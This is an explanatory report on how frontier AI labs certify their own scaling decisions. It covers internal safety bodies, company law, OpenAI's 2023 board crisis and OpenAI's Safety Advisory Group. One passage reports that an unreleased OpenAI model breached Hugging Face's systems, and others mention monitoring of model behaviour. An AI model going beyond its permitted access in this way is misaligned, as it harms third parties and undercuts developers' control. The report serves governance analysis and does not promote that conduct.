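# How frontier AI labs certify their own scaling decisions: internal safety bodies and their authority

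## What it means for a lab to certify its own scaling decisions

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A lab makes a scaling decision when it decides to train a more capable model, let its own staff use one, or release one to the public. Each time, someone at the lab must also judge whether the safeguards are good enough for that step. In this report, certifying a scaling decision means making that judgement on the lab's behalf, though the labs themselves use the terms "approve", "determine" and "recommend". The safeguards include filters that block dangerous requests, monitoring of the model's behaviour, and security that protects its weights (the numbers learned in training that make up the model) from theft.

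Who judges whether safeguards are sufficient matters more now that leaders at Anthropic and OpenAI want the pace of AI progress to depend on that judgement. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), outlined five principles for American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Under one of them, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), the law could block the training or use of a model whose abilities had passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence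 to preserve human control* (2026).

Someone has to decide whether a lab's demonstration is sufficient. Amodei would have state agencies or licensed third parties conduct mandatory testing. Altman and Brockman proposed a first measure of whether a developer can reliably monitor a model, but did not specify who would judge. Some critics want a ban instead. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who would outlaw AI "too powerful for humans to control". A ban would also require someone to decide which systems it covers.

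For now, developers mostly judge their own scaling decisions. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes Amodei's essay as a warning against trusting big tech to regulate itself. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic writes that it would probably be best for third parties to determine which safety arguments are adequate, but it leaves the final determination about its own models to its chief executive and one designated member of staff. New York's RAISE Act will not change who decides. From 1 January 2027, it will impose extra duties on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models above a set amount of computation. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* lists duties to register, publish a safety framework, report incidents and file summaries of risk assessments for internal use,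 none of which requires developers to ask permission.

### Thresholds and the people who read them

Each of the three labs publishes a frontier safety framework, a policy that links dangerous capabilities to the safeguards they require. The usual device is the capability threshold: a level of dangerous ability which, once a model reaches it, calls for stronger protection. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels. OpenAI undertakes not to deploy a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. If a model reaches "Critical", it also wants safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans a release. (A lab can have more than one such document. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* deals with legal requirements, including those of the EU's AI Act, and overlaps with the older policy.)

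Anthropic's thresholds show how much judgement these decisions involve. One covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. Another covers AI that automates AI research. It is met if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if two years' worth of AI progress happens in one and automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the speedup.

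Applying words like "significantly", "sufficiently" and "plausible" takes judgment, and two honest people could reach different conclusions. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will settle whether a model has passed a threshold, and it notes that one actor's idea of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. It is therefore odd for a framework to omit who makes these judgments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's document 25% on a criterion about reporting its governance structure, because the company had described a fairly clear process (plan, evaluate and mitigate, decide) without enough detail on which bodies carry it out.

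### One model, from budget to release

Take an invented model, Heron, at an invented lab.

Heron starts as a budget request from research managers, who want several months on the company's largest computing cluster. With no model to test yet, the company can only forecast from how the last model scored, how abilities grew on smaller runs, and what the security team thinks of its own defences. Saying no is easier at this stage than it will be later, and labs do sometimes postpone a run. Anthropic moved its next model's pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a huge body of data, from November 2026 to January 2027. It wanted the time to improve security and alignment (how well the model's behaviour matches its developer's intentions). The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports Amodei as saying that no incident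 had prompted the delay, and that he would extend it if progress by January did not satisfy him.

Training then begins with pretraining, followed by reinforcement learning, in which Heron attempts tasks, often with software tools, and the training process strengthens whatever worked. Engineers save checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model, and evaluation staff test them. The evidence now consists of test scores and logs of what Heron did. The lab can pause the run, change it or cut its network access. This stage can carry risk even though no customer has used the model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons to strengthen safeguards across all stages of training. They are a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and preliminary evidence that OpenAI's unreleased model Astra might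 meet the Critical threshold for cyberattack. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that a separate unreleased OpenAI model had breached Hugging Face's systems, and that OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned run.

The next stage is internal deployment, when the lab's own engineers get Heron and may use it to write code, run experiments and help design its successor. A lab can pass through this stage without a decision more easily than any other, because no launch date forces a meeting. It is also the stage outsiders see least. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) found limited external oversight of such use. They want developers to disclose what the internal models can do, how staff use them, what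 safety measures apply and who governs their use. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any it has publicly analysed, but the analysis can still appear after engineers have started using the model. Amodei's legislative outline includes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a lab uses a powerful new model to improve future ones. InfoCom reports that his company, Anthropic, plans to try a wait of 14 days.

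External deployment, when customers or the public get access, comes last. By then there is plenty of evidence about the model. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that staff write one report on capabilities and another on safeguards, and an internal advisory group reviews both, assesses the remaining risk and recommends whether the model is safe enough to deploy. There is also less left to decide, because the company has spent the money, the sales staff have a date, and the engineers have been using the model for weeks. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes a release as only the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, and points to the earlier choices that make it inevitable, such as which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor. A safety body that first reviews Heron in launch week has to work with the results of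 all those choices.

At every stage, most of the evidence comes from the people who built Heron or their colleagues. Outside testers have mostly worked through external interfaces shortly before release, according to GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, although the risks depend on how a developer uses and governs its models internally. Chief executives have recently committed to hosting embedded assessors, who are outside evaluators with employee-like access to systems, staff and documents. These assessors could supply some of the evidence that now comes from the lab's own staff, but their presence would not by itself change who makes the decision.

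### Five powers

"Oversight" can mean at least five things, and a lab may describe its governance without making clear which one it means.

- The power to be informed. The body receives the assessment, possibly after the decision. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, normally approve a Risk Report (a periodic assessment of the company's models) and then share it with the board.
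- The power to advise. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends safeguards, and senior management can approve or reject the recommendation.
- The power to approve. Nothing moves until the body agrees. The same two people at Anthropic hold this power over development and deployment plans.
- The power to refuse. The body can halt what others have already decided to do. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a committee of its nonprofit parent's board, can delay or halt a release.
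- The power to choose or remove the people who decide. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in the company, can elect and remove a majority of the board.

(Google DeepMind relies on internal review councils.)

The power to approve a launch differs from the power to refuse one in what happens when the body does nothing. If a launch needs approval, it can't go ahead until the body acts. If the body can only refuse, the launch goes ahead unless the body's members learn of the plan in time, understand it and are willing to oppose it. The power to advise is weaker than either. Rosenbacke and colleagues make the power to stop the test: "Not recommend stopping. Not request a delay. Not publish concerns. Stop it." They compare it to a rocket launch, where controllers poll every station and a single "no-go" holds the rocket.

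The power to appoint and remove may be the strongest of these powers over a few years, but it can be worth very little over a few days. Suppose Heron's lab has a trust that can elect directors and do nothing else. On Monday the chief executive approves a launch for Thursday. On Tuesday the trustees read the risk assessment and think it is poor. They have no vote on the launch, so they have to agree among themselves, find people willing to serve as directors, elect them and wait for the new board to meet. The board must then order the chief executive to stop, or replace the chief executive with someone who will. Even if everyone hurries, customers will have had Heron since Thursday. The lab can still cut off access, but it cannot undo what users have already done, and if it had published the weights it could not get them back. The trustees' power may still deter a chief executive from proposing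 a reckless launch for fear of losing the job, but only if the chief executive believes that the trustees would act.

### The minimum of company law

Shareholders own a company and ordinarily elect its board of directors. The board hires and can dismiss the chief executive, who runs the business day to day with other managers. Many large American companies incorporate in Delaware, where directors owe a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves properly before they decide, and the duty of loyalty requires them to put the interests of the company and its shareholders above their own. Courts seldom second-guess a decision that directors made in good faith and on reasonable information.

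A board may therefore let the chief executive decide on model launches, and it can usually take that authority back. A board committee has the powers the board gives it. A staff safety group, however senior its members, generally has no independent standing in company law. The board or the managers created it by policy and can rewrite that policy. At Anthropic, for example, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board can approve them after consulting the trust.

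Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is the company through which OpenAI runs its business. Directors of such a company must balance shareholders' financial interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. The law does not specify how much weight to give each. Directors who want to hold back a profitable model can cite the public purpose if shareholders complain, but the public has no right to make them hold it back. In Delaware, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how directors balance these interests.

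The other form is the nonprofit parent. A nonprofit has no shareholders. Its directors owe their duties to its charitable purpose, and a state attorney general can hold them to it. A nonprofit that controls a company does so mainly by choosing the company's directors. OpenAI's parent is a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, while Google DeepMind's is Alphabet, an ordinary listed corporation.

### The three lines model

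A board with full legal authority can still be poorly placed to use it, because non-executive directors work part-time and get most of their information from executives. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Schuett (2022) argued that these directors need an independent ally inside the company, and proposed that AI developers adopt a risk management model common in banking and aviation.

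The model divides risk work among three groups, or "lines". The first line is the people who build and sell the product, who take the risks and have to manage them. At a lab these are the research leads and the executives above them. The second line is the risk and compliance staff, who help, monitor and challenge the first. The third line is the internal auditors, who check the work of the other two and report directly to the board, so that bad news does not have to pass through the managers it concerns. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75% said their organisation followed the model. In 2022, Schuett found no sign that the big technology companies or the smaller AI labs followed it.

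Schuett looked for high-quality studies of whether the model reduces risk and found none, and he says his own case rests on plausibility. Critics say that risk staff are too close to the people pursuing profits, often lack the expertise to challenge them, and may not realise that they see only what the builders choose to show them. When several groups are in charge, each can also assume that another is handling the problem. In other industries, people also complain that internal audit arrives too late or sides with management. Schuett replies that such failures come from how a company sets up the function and whom it hires, which seems right. It also means that a complete organisation chart is weak evidence of safety.

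The model is still useful for classifying the labs' safety bodies. OpenAI's advisory group resembles the risk staff because it challenges the builders from inside management. Anthropic's chief executive belongs to two groups, since he leads the company that takes the risk and also decides whether its risk assessment is adequate. The closest thing to an independent audit in Anthropic's policy is a third-party review, about once a year, of whether the company followed its main procedures. The reviewers do not judge whether the resulting decisions were good.

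### Four questions for every safety body

The same four questions apply to each of the bodies in the sections that follow.

1. Which decisions reach it? A body that sees only public releases has no say over planning, training or internal use, where a model can already do harm.
2. On whose evidence does it decide? It may have its own staff and auditors, or only a report from the team that wants to proceed.
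3. Who can overrule it? The written rules give part of the answer and past conduct gives the rest. Rosenbacke and colleagues treat a stop authority that nobody has used or tested as "a claim, not a fact".
4. Who appoints, pays and removes its members? People whose salary, shares or seat depend on the chief executive may find a veto expensive to use.

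## The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. By the following Tuesday they had agreed to reinstate him, and most of them had agreed to leave. Boards at frontier labs rarely use their strongest powers in public, so people debating whether such boards can restrain anyone often cite this episode. The evidence has improved because most of the participants later testified under oath in a lawsuit.

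### A board without investors

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a for-profit company to raise capital and kept the nonprofit's board in charge of both. By November 2023 the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the president and board chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of a Georgetown University centre that studies security and emerging technology. Microsoft invested $10 billion that year but had no board seat. In its announcement of the dismissal, OpenAI (2023) said that its independent directors held no equity in the company.

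Investors could not outvote the board, and four directors could dismiss the chief executive. McCauley testified that she had been "cautiously optimistic" about this structure when she joined in 2018, because its designers had meant it to resist pressure from investors. But according to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she said that it depended on the organisation's leaders keeping the board informed.

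She gave that evidence in *Musk v. Altman*. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who later started a competitor, xAI, accused the company of abandoning its charitable purpose. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The jury did not have to decide whether the directors were right to dismiss Altman, so its verdict does not settle that question. The testimony is the best source on what the directors knew, but several witnesses had something at stake. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer in 2023, now runs her own AI company. Sutskever also left to found one, still has a financial interest in OpenAI, and thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers.

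### The case against Altman

In a deposition on 1 October 2025, Sutskever said that for at least a year he had considered replacing Altman. He had waited until most of the directors were not "obviously friendly with Sam", which was the case once several directors had left the board. He took his complaints to the three independent directors, one of whom, most likely D'Angelo, asked him for screenshots as evidence.

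Sutskever sent the directors a 52-page memo. On the first page, he accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying, undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He did not send it to Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions with the directors, he would "find a way to make them disappear".

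Most of the screenshots, perhaps all, came from Murati. Sutskever believed her and did not check her accounts with the other people involved. When a lawyer asked why not, he said it had not occurred to him. His memo suggested that the directors talk to certain colleagues, but he did not know whether anyone had.

Toner's removal from the board had also been under discussion. In October 2023 she published an article that, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. He thought this was close to "obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director, talked to Altman about whether she should leave the board, and at one point supported the idea. The directors who wanted Altman out could not be sure of keeping their majority for long.

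### From 17 to 22 November

The board voted on Thursday 16 November and announced its decision on Friday 17 November. Altman would leave his job and the board, and Murati would run the company until the directors found a successor. The only reason they gave was that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered its work. Brockman lost the chair but was to keep his job. Fortune (2023) reported that he resigned within hours, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) noted that three more people left that day, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki.

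Over the weekend of 18 and 19 November, the directors discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have run the combined company. Sutskever did not know which side approached the other first. He remembered Toner as the director who most supported the idea, and remembered being very unhappy about it himself. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended very quickly.

OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would not survive unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would go against its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. McCauley testified that she and other directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

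Murati had supplied much of the evidence, but she testified that she wanted Altman to stay and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) quotes her fear that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". When Altman texted her to ask whether things were going well or badly, she replied, "Sam this is very bad." On Sunday the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days.

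By Monday 20 November, Microsoft had offered to hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research group. The same day, OpenAI's employees sent the directors a letter demanding that the board resign and bring Altman back. They threatened to join him at Microsoft, which they said had promised a job to everyone at OpenAI. Early headlines gave 700 signatures, but the number grew as the letter circulated, and *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* gives more than 750, from a staff of roughly 770. Sutskever also signed. Fortune (2026) reports that he said at the trial he did so to try to keep the company from being destroyed.

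The employees also had money at stake. Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, had been preparing to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The crisis put the sale in doubt, since few buyers would pay that price for a company whose staff were about to leave. The sale went ahead in early 2024, after Altman's return.

Late on Tuesday 21 November the two sides reached an agreement, and by Wednesday 22 November Altman was chief executive again. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed on and was joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Altman and Brockman did not regain their board seats at that point. Microsoft soon obtained a non-voting observer on the board.

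Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until the end of 2024, testified that she had worried about the new directors, who she thought lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced. Three more new directors joined in March 2024, when Altman also regained his seat. OpenAI introduced the new members by stressing their experience of running global organisations, dealing with regulators and serving on boards.

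### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint panel for reviewing models before release, the Deployment Safety Board, which was separate from OpenAI's board of directors. Several complaints about Altman concerned what he had told people, or failed to tell them, about this panel.

The oldest incident dates to 2022, when Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 in a version of Bing in India before the panel had approved the model. In a letter to Altman, members of Congress Warren and Trahan noted that Microsoft first denied the test, then reversed itself after a former OpenAI employee came forward. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* counts the test among the red flags that led the board to dismiss Altman. Nothing suggests that the test hurt anyone, but Campbell was concerned about the process and wanted safety procedures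 "we know are being followed reliably".

What Altman told the directors about approvals is also disputed. Keach Hagey reported in *The Wall Street Journal* in March 2025 that Altman had assured them in the winter of 2022 that the panel had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4, but that Toner asked for proof and found approval for only one. (Lawyers used the article as an exhibit when they questioned Sutskever.) Toner herself made a more general complaint in a podcast interview in May 2024, saying that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so the directors could not tell how well those processes worked.

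The dispute that came up most at the trial concerned GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced eleven days before the dismissal. Murati testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided that a new model did not need to go before the panel. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) recounts that when a lawyer asked whether he had been telling the truth, she said "No." According to TechYes (2026), Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel. Sutskever cited the episode in his memo as an example of lying but never spoke to Kwon about it.

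Whether GPT-4 Turbo actually skipped the review is much less certain. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that it did. When OpenAI's lawyer questioned Sutskever, he did not know whether the model had gone through the panel or whether Altman had supported or opposed a review. "I thought I knew it," he said of his view in 2023, but his knowledge was second-hand. One witness has therefore given sworn, first-hand testimony that Altman misreported the lawyers' advice, but the claim that he released the model unreviewed rests only on a lawyer's contention. CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Altman told the court he did not agree with testimony that portrayed him as dishonest. Gold and Delouya (2026) report in *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI* that when Molo pressed Altman on the directors' accusations, he mostly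 asked for the specific testimony or said he was unaware of it.

The panel's authority was weak. If an executive can decide whether a model needs review by citing legal advice that nobody else has seen, then the people who want to release the model also control whether it is reviewed. The panel was also still developing its review methods. Toner testified that there was no clear-cut way to test a model for safety, and Lopatto (2026) reports that she described the panel's methods as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

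The directors were often uninformed about releases as well. According to the Daily Journal, Toner said that they learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from social media, and that she was used to this sort of thing. Shivon Zilis, who was on the board then and has close personal and business ties to Musk, said the directors "voiced extreme concern" about a launch without any communication to the board.

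### What WilmerHale found

The new board commissioned an inquiry, and on 8 December 2023 a special committee hired the law firm WilmerHale. Its lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and executives. They finished in March 2024. OpenAI published a summary, but O'Brien and Hadero note that it did not release the full report.

Parts of the summary favour the old board. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion and that their public statement of 17 November accurately described their decision and reasons. According to OODAloop (2024), Taylor told reporters that they had acted in good faith. WilmerHale was more critical of the process, finding that the directors had moved on a shortened timetable without warning important stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond.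 It also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

WilmerHale found that the board removed Altman because trust between him and the directors had broken down. According to the summary, the decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security", or about the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers or business partners.

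That finding deserves a lot of weight. WilmerHale saw far more documents than any outsider has and interviewed people within months of the events, while the trial witnesses testified more than two years later. Murati's testimony also supports the finding, since she called her own criticism of Altman "completely management related". D'Angelo, one of the four directors who had removed Altman, was on the board that unanimously backed him after the review.

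There is reason to be cautious about the investigation because the committee's members, Taylor and Summers, had joined the board under the agreement that restored Altman, and the public has only the committee's summary. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt their independence, but could not say whether the investigation was sound.

The finding is also narrow. WilmerHale ruled out two reasons for the dismissal: concern about unsafe products, and concern about false statements to investors, customers and partners. It did not rule out concern about statements to the directors, and it accepted that the board dismissed the chief executive for a lack of candour towards them. A director who believed GPT-4 Turbo was harmless, but had caught him misreporting what the safety panel approved, could vote to dismiss him for that alone. Her reason would still matter for safety, because she would have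 to depend on his word about the next model. WilmerHale's finding and Toner's account can therefore both be true.

### Could the staff and Microsoft overrule the board?

Many people concluded that OpenAI's investors could overrule its nonprofit board. Scientific American's *OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* describes the company as controlled by venture capitalists and Microsoft, "corporate structure be damned", with the board subordinate to Altman, who was in turn subordinate to his financial backers.

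The directors had legal control of OpenAI, but its value lay mostly in employees who could resign and computing power that Microsoft supplied. Employees usually give something up when they resign, but Microsoft's offer to hire them meant they could keep their colleagues, their leader and their work. The share sale gave them a further reason to want Altman back. Once nearly all of them had signed the letter threatening to resign, the directors could not keep their authority without losing almost all the staff.

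Nobody legally overruled the directors. Altman lost his job as soon as they dismissed him, and he got it back only because they agreed. In return, Altman and Brockman initially stayed off the new board, D'Angelo remained on it, and an outside firm investigated. Toner's answer to the executives shows that at least one director was prepared to consider letting the company fail instead. A board willing to do that is hard to coerce, but this one was not willing as a group, and Sutskever had signed the employees' letter by Monday.

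The signatures were not a vote of confidence in Altman either. Sutskever signed to save the company, but according to 97.9 WEVE, he still testified in 2026 that Altman's conduct had been "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe and very capable AI. It is not known how many others signed out of loyalty, to protect their shares, or for fear of losing their jobs.

### Would better preparation have changed the outcome?

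Much of the case that the directors botched Altman's firing comes from their own side. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience "in board matters". He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way, which was a serious misjudgement because the plan depended on their staying. The directors gave a one-sentence reason on Friday and had little to add when executives asked for more, even for Murati, who had provided much of the evidence against him. The board would have been in a stronger position on Monday if it had interviewed the witnesses, briefed Microsoft and lined up a lasting successor.

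But the board was hasty partly because a slow, open inquiry into a chief executive is hard to run when he sits on the board and might win back the majority. Sutskever expected Altman to shut down the discussions if he heard of them, and briefing Microsoft or senior staff beforehand would have made him more likely to find out.

It is also far from clear that a fuller explanation would have kept the staff behind the board. WilmerHale's lawyers later reviewed the complaints at length, and the new board kept Altman. He also remained chief executive after the trial put accusations of dishonesty from several former colleagues on the public record. But by then he had a board that backed him and a company that had recovered, so these outcomes only suggest what a good explanation might have done on the first weekend. Poor preparation probably explains why the board lost so quickly. I put less weight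 on it as the reason the board lost at all, since the share sale and Microsoft's offer would have existed anyway.

### A quarrel about one man

On another reading, the crisis was about personal trust and has little to do with how labs make decisions about safety. WilmerHale's finding and most of the testimony support this reading. Toner described "a pattern of behavior" with no single cause, concerning Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. McCauley similarly cited resistance to oversight, lies, and concerns from senior leaders. Neither said the board dismissed Altman to stop a dangerous model.

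Trust in the chief executive and oversight of safety were hard to separate at OpenAI, because the independent directors had no staff of their own to tell them what the Deployment Safety Board had approved. McCauley testified to "real doubts" about whether they could believe what Altman told them, and she connected those doubts to a time when the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. David Schizer, a scholar of nonprofit governance whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, argued that a board could not accept a chief executive who released a model without a safety review and falsely said that none was required, even if the model turned out to be safe. He assumed that Molo could prove those facts, which remain in dispute, but the principle does not depend on them.

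The crisis was about trust, and it bears on safety decisions in only one respect, which is whether the people with authority can rely on the information they receive. It does not show whether OpenAI's directors would have judged a model's risks well with good information.

Toner and McCauley concluded from their time on the board that "even with every advantage", self-governance of the kind OpenAI used would not be enough, and that regulation was necessary, as quoted in Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members*. Their experience is good evidence that a board can lose a fight with its chief executive, but weaker evidence about self-governance in general, because a board with its own safety staff, or one whose employees had nowhere else to work, might have fared better.

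### The power nobody used

The directors used their power to remove the chief executive, but they did not order the withdrawal of GPT-4 Turbo, which was already out when they voted, or halt any other release or training run. As the governing body for all of OpenAI's activities, they could presumably have given such an order, but no one found out whether management would have obeyed.

Refusing to approve a product might have gone better for the board than firing Altman. Employees who would follow a popular leader to Microsoft might not resign over a three-month delay. Directors can also support a delay with test results, which are easier to explain than a pattern of behaviour, and lift it once the safeguards improve. But delaying an important product would also have hurt Microsoft and the share sale, and the directors would have needed honest reports from management to know they had a reason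 to refuse.

OpenAI made the board's power over releases explicit in the safety plan it published in December 2023. Altman and his leadership team would decide on releases, and the board could reverse their decisions, The Edge Singapore reported. OpenAI later gave oversight of safety to a board committee, the Safety and Security Committee. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has a power closer to the one OpenAI's directors used in 2023, since it can replace the directors who choose the chief executive. Its trustees would face the same difficulty as OpenAI's directors if the staff and investors took the chief executive's side.

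## OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

Less than a month after Altman's return, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) created the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of the company's own staff. The SAG would review the evidence on catastrophic risks from OpenAI's most dangerous models and advise management on what to do. Management could reject this advice, and still can.

### Which rules apply

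OpenAI replaced the 2023 draft with a second version in April 2025, and that version still appears to be in force. In August 2026 the company announced a rewrite, as its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that mostly dated from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework*. It also changed some safeguards immediately, but neither those changes nor the rewrite affects who makes the decisions. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* describes a new monitoring system meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. The monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

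The posts OpenAI listed under its *Safety* heading between 7 October and 9 November 2026 do not include a revised framework, and the company has kept using the old levels. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI declared Astra its first model at the Critical level and linked to the April 2025 announcement. In November it gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI had written in the 2025 version that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical.

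Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the group reviews every deployment in scope. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, OpenAI describes a safety review before each stage of a model's life and writes that the resulting determinations "may be reviewed" with the group. OpenAI may only be describing the same process loosely, but if it means "may" literally, some decisions no longer reach the group.

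### From test results to a decision

If Heron, the invented model from the first section, belonged to OpenAI, the first step would be to establish whether the 2025 framework covers it. The framework covers every frontier model OpenAI plans to release. It also covers agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that only OpenAI's staff will use, if they substantially advance what its systems can do. A major change to an existing model, such as publishing its weights, can be covered too. In unclear cases, the advisory group makes the final decision.

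OpenAI's staff then run automated tests, having decided in advance which scores suggest that a model has reached a threshold. They test a version of Heron that almost never refuses a request, and give it the best available tools, to find out what a determined attacker could get out of it. Even so, they treat the result as a lower bound. They send the scores to the group in a Capabilities Report.

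The group can conclude that Heron has or has not crossed a threshold. It can also ask for a "deep dive", which might involve laboratory studies, outside evaluators, or experts who try to draw dangerous behaviour out of the model.

If Heron has crossed a threshold, the group also needs a Safeguards Report, which sets out the ways Heron could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, how well those safeguards work, and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find them insufficient and propose better safeguards or a more restricted release. These options do not include recommending against release outright, although a finding that the safeguards are insufficient should prevent release until someone improves them. OpenAI also asks the group to keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible. In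 the 2023 draft, OpenAI called a pause in deployment or development a potentially necessary last resort.

The recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone they designate. That person makes the go/no-go decision and accepts any remaining risk.

When a risk develops suddenly, the group uses a fast track to process the report urgently, and its chair works with management on an immediate response. In a hypothetical example OpenAI gave in 2023, staff discover a much more effective way of prompting a model. They now forecast that a model will reach Critical in cybersecurity within six months, once its training finishes. The group and the chief executive both accept the forecast, so OpenAI does not continue training until it has reduced the expected risk and protected the model from theft.

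The board's Safety and Security Committee is above management and can review decisions and demand reports. The board can reverse a decision or order a different course.

### From scores to judgement

Under the 2023 draft, staff ran the same tests on each model with and without its safeguards, and each time scored its risk as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI could release a model only if its score with safeguards was medium or below, and could develop it further only if that score was high or below.

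In 2025 OpenAI called that method flawed and dropped it. This seems right, because a model trained to refuse may do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and still reveal that knowledge to someone who words the request differently. Staff now assess each safeguard separately, and the group judges whether the safeguards together "sufficiently minimize" the risk. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes this as a stronger requirement. The change also makes the group's opinion more important, since a director could compare a score with a limit but cannot easily check a judgement.

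OpenAI removed some of the rules for reporting the group's judgement to the board, even as that judgement came to matter more. Under the 2023 draft, a dedicated Preparedness team ran the evaluations and sent a monthly report to the group, management and the board. When the group's chair forwarded a case to management, the board received it too, and directors were to receive the documents they needed without asking. The 2025 version has no monthly report and no duty to share each case. It gives the committee "visibility into processes" and the right to ask for more. The committee may still receive as much as the board did before, but the written rules no longer guarantee it.

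Two other checks weakened. In the 2023 draft, OpenAI promised that independent third parties would audit its evaluations and that it would run safety drills at least once a year. It now uses outside evaluators when it thinks a deployment warrants them and they are available, and it prioritizes continuous testing of its safeguards over drills.

OpenAI also changed which dangers the group reviews. The 2023 draft covered persuasion, and in its first worked example the group handled a model that was dangerously good at it. The 2025 version leaves persuasion to other policies, such as a ban on using OpenAI's products for political campaigning. Goldman and Kahn (2025) led their report, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, with this change. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that much of the risk needed society-wide solutions. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework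 2.0*, the blogger thezvi agreed that society has to respond to many aspects of persuasion but thought OpenAI should still track it.

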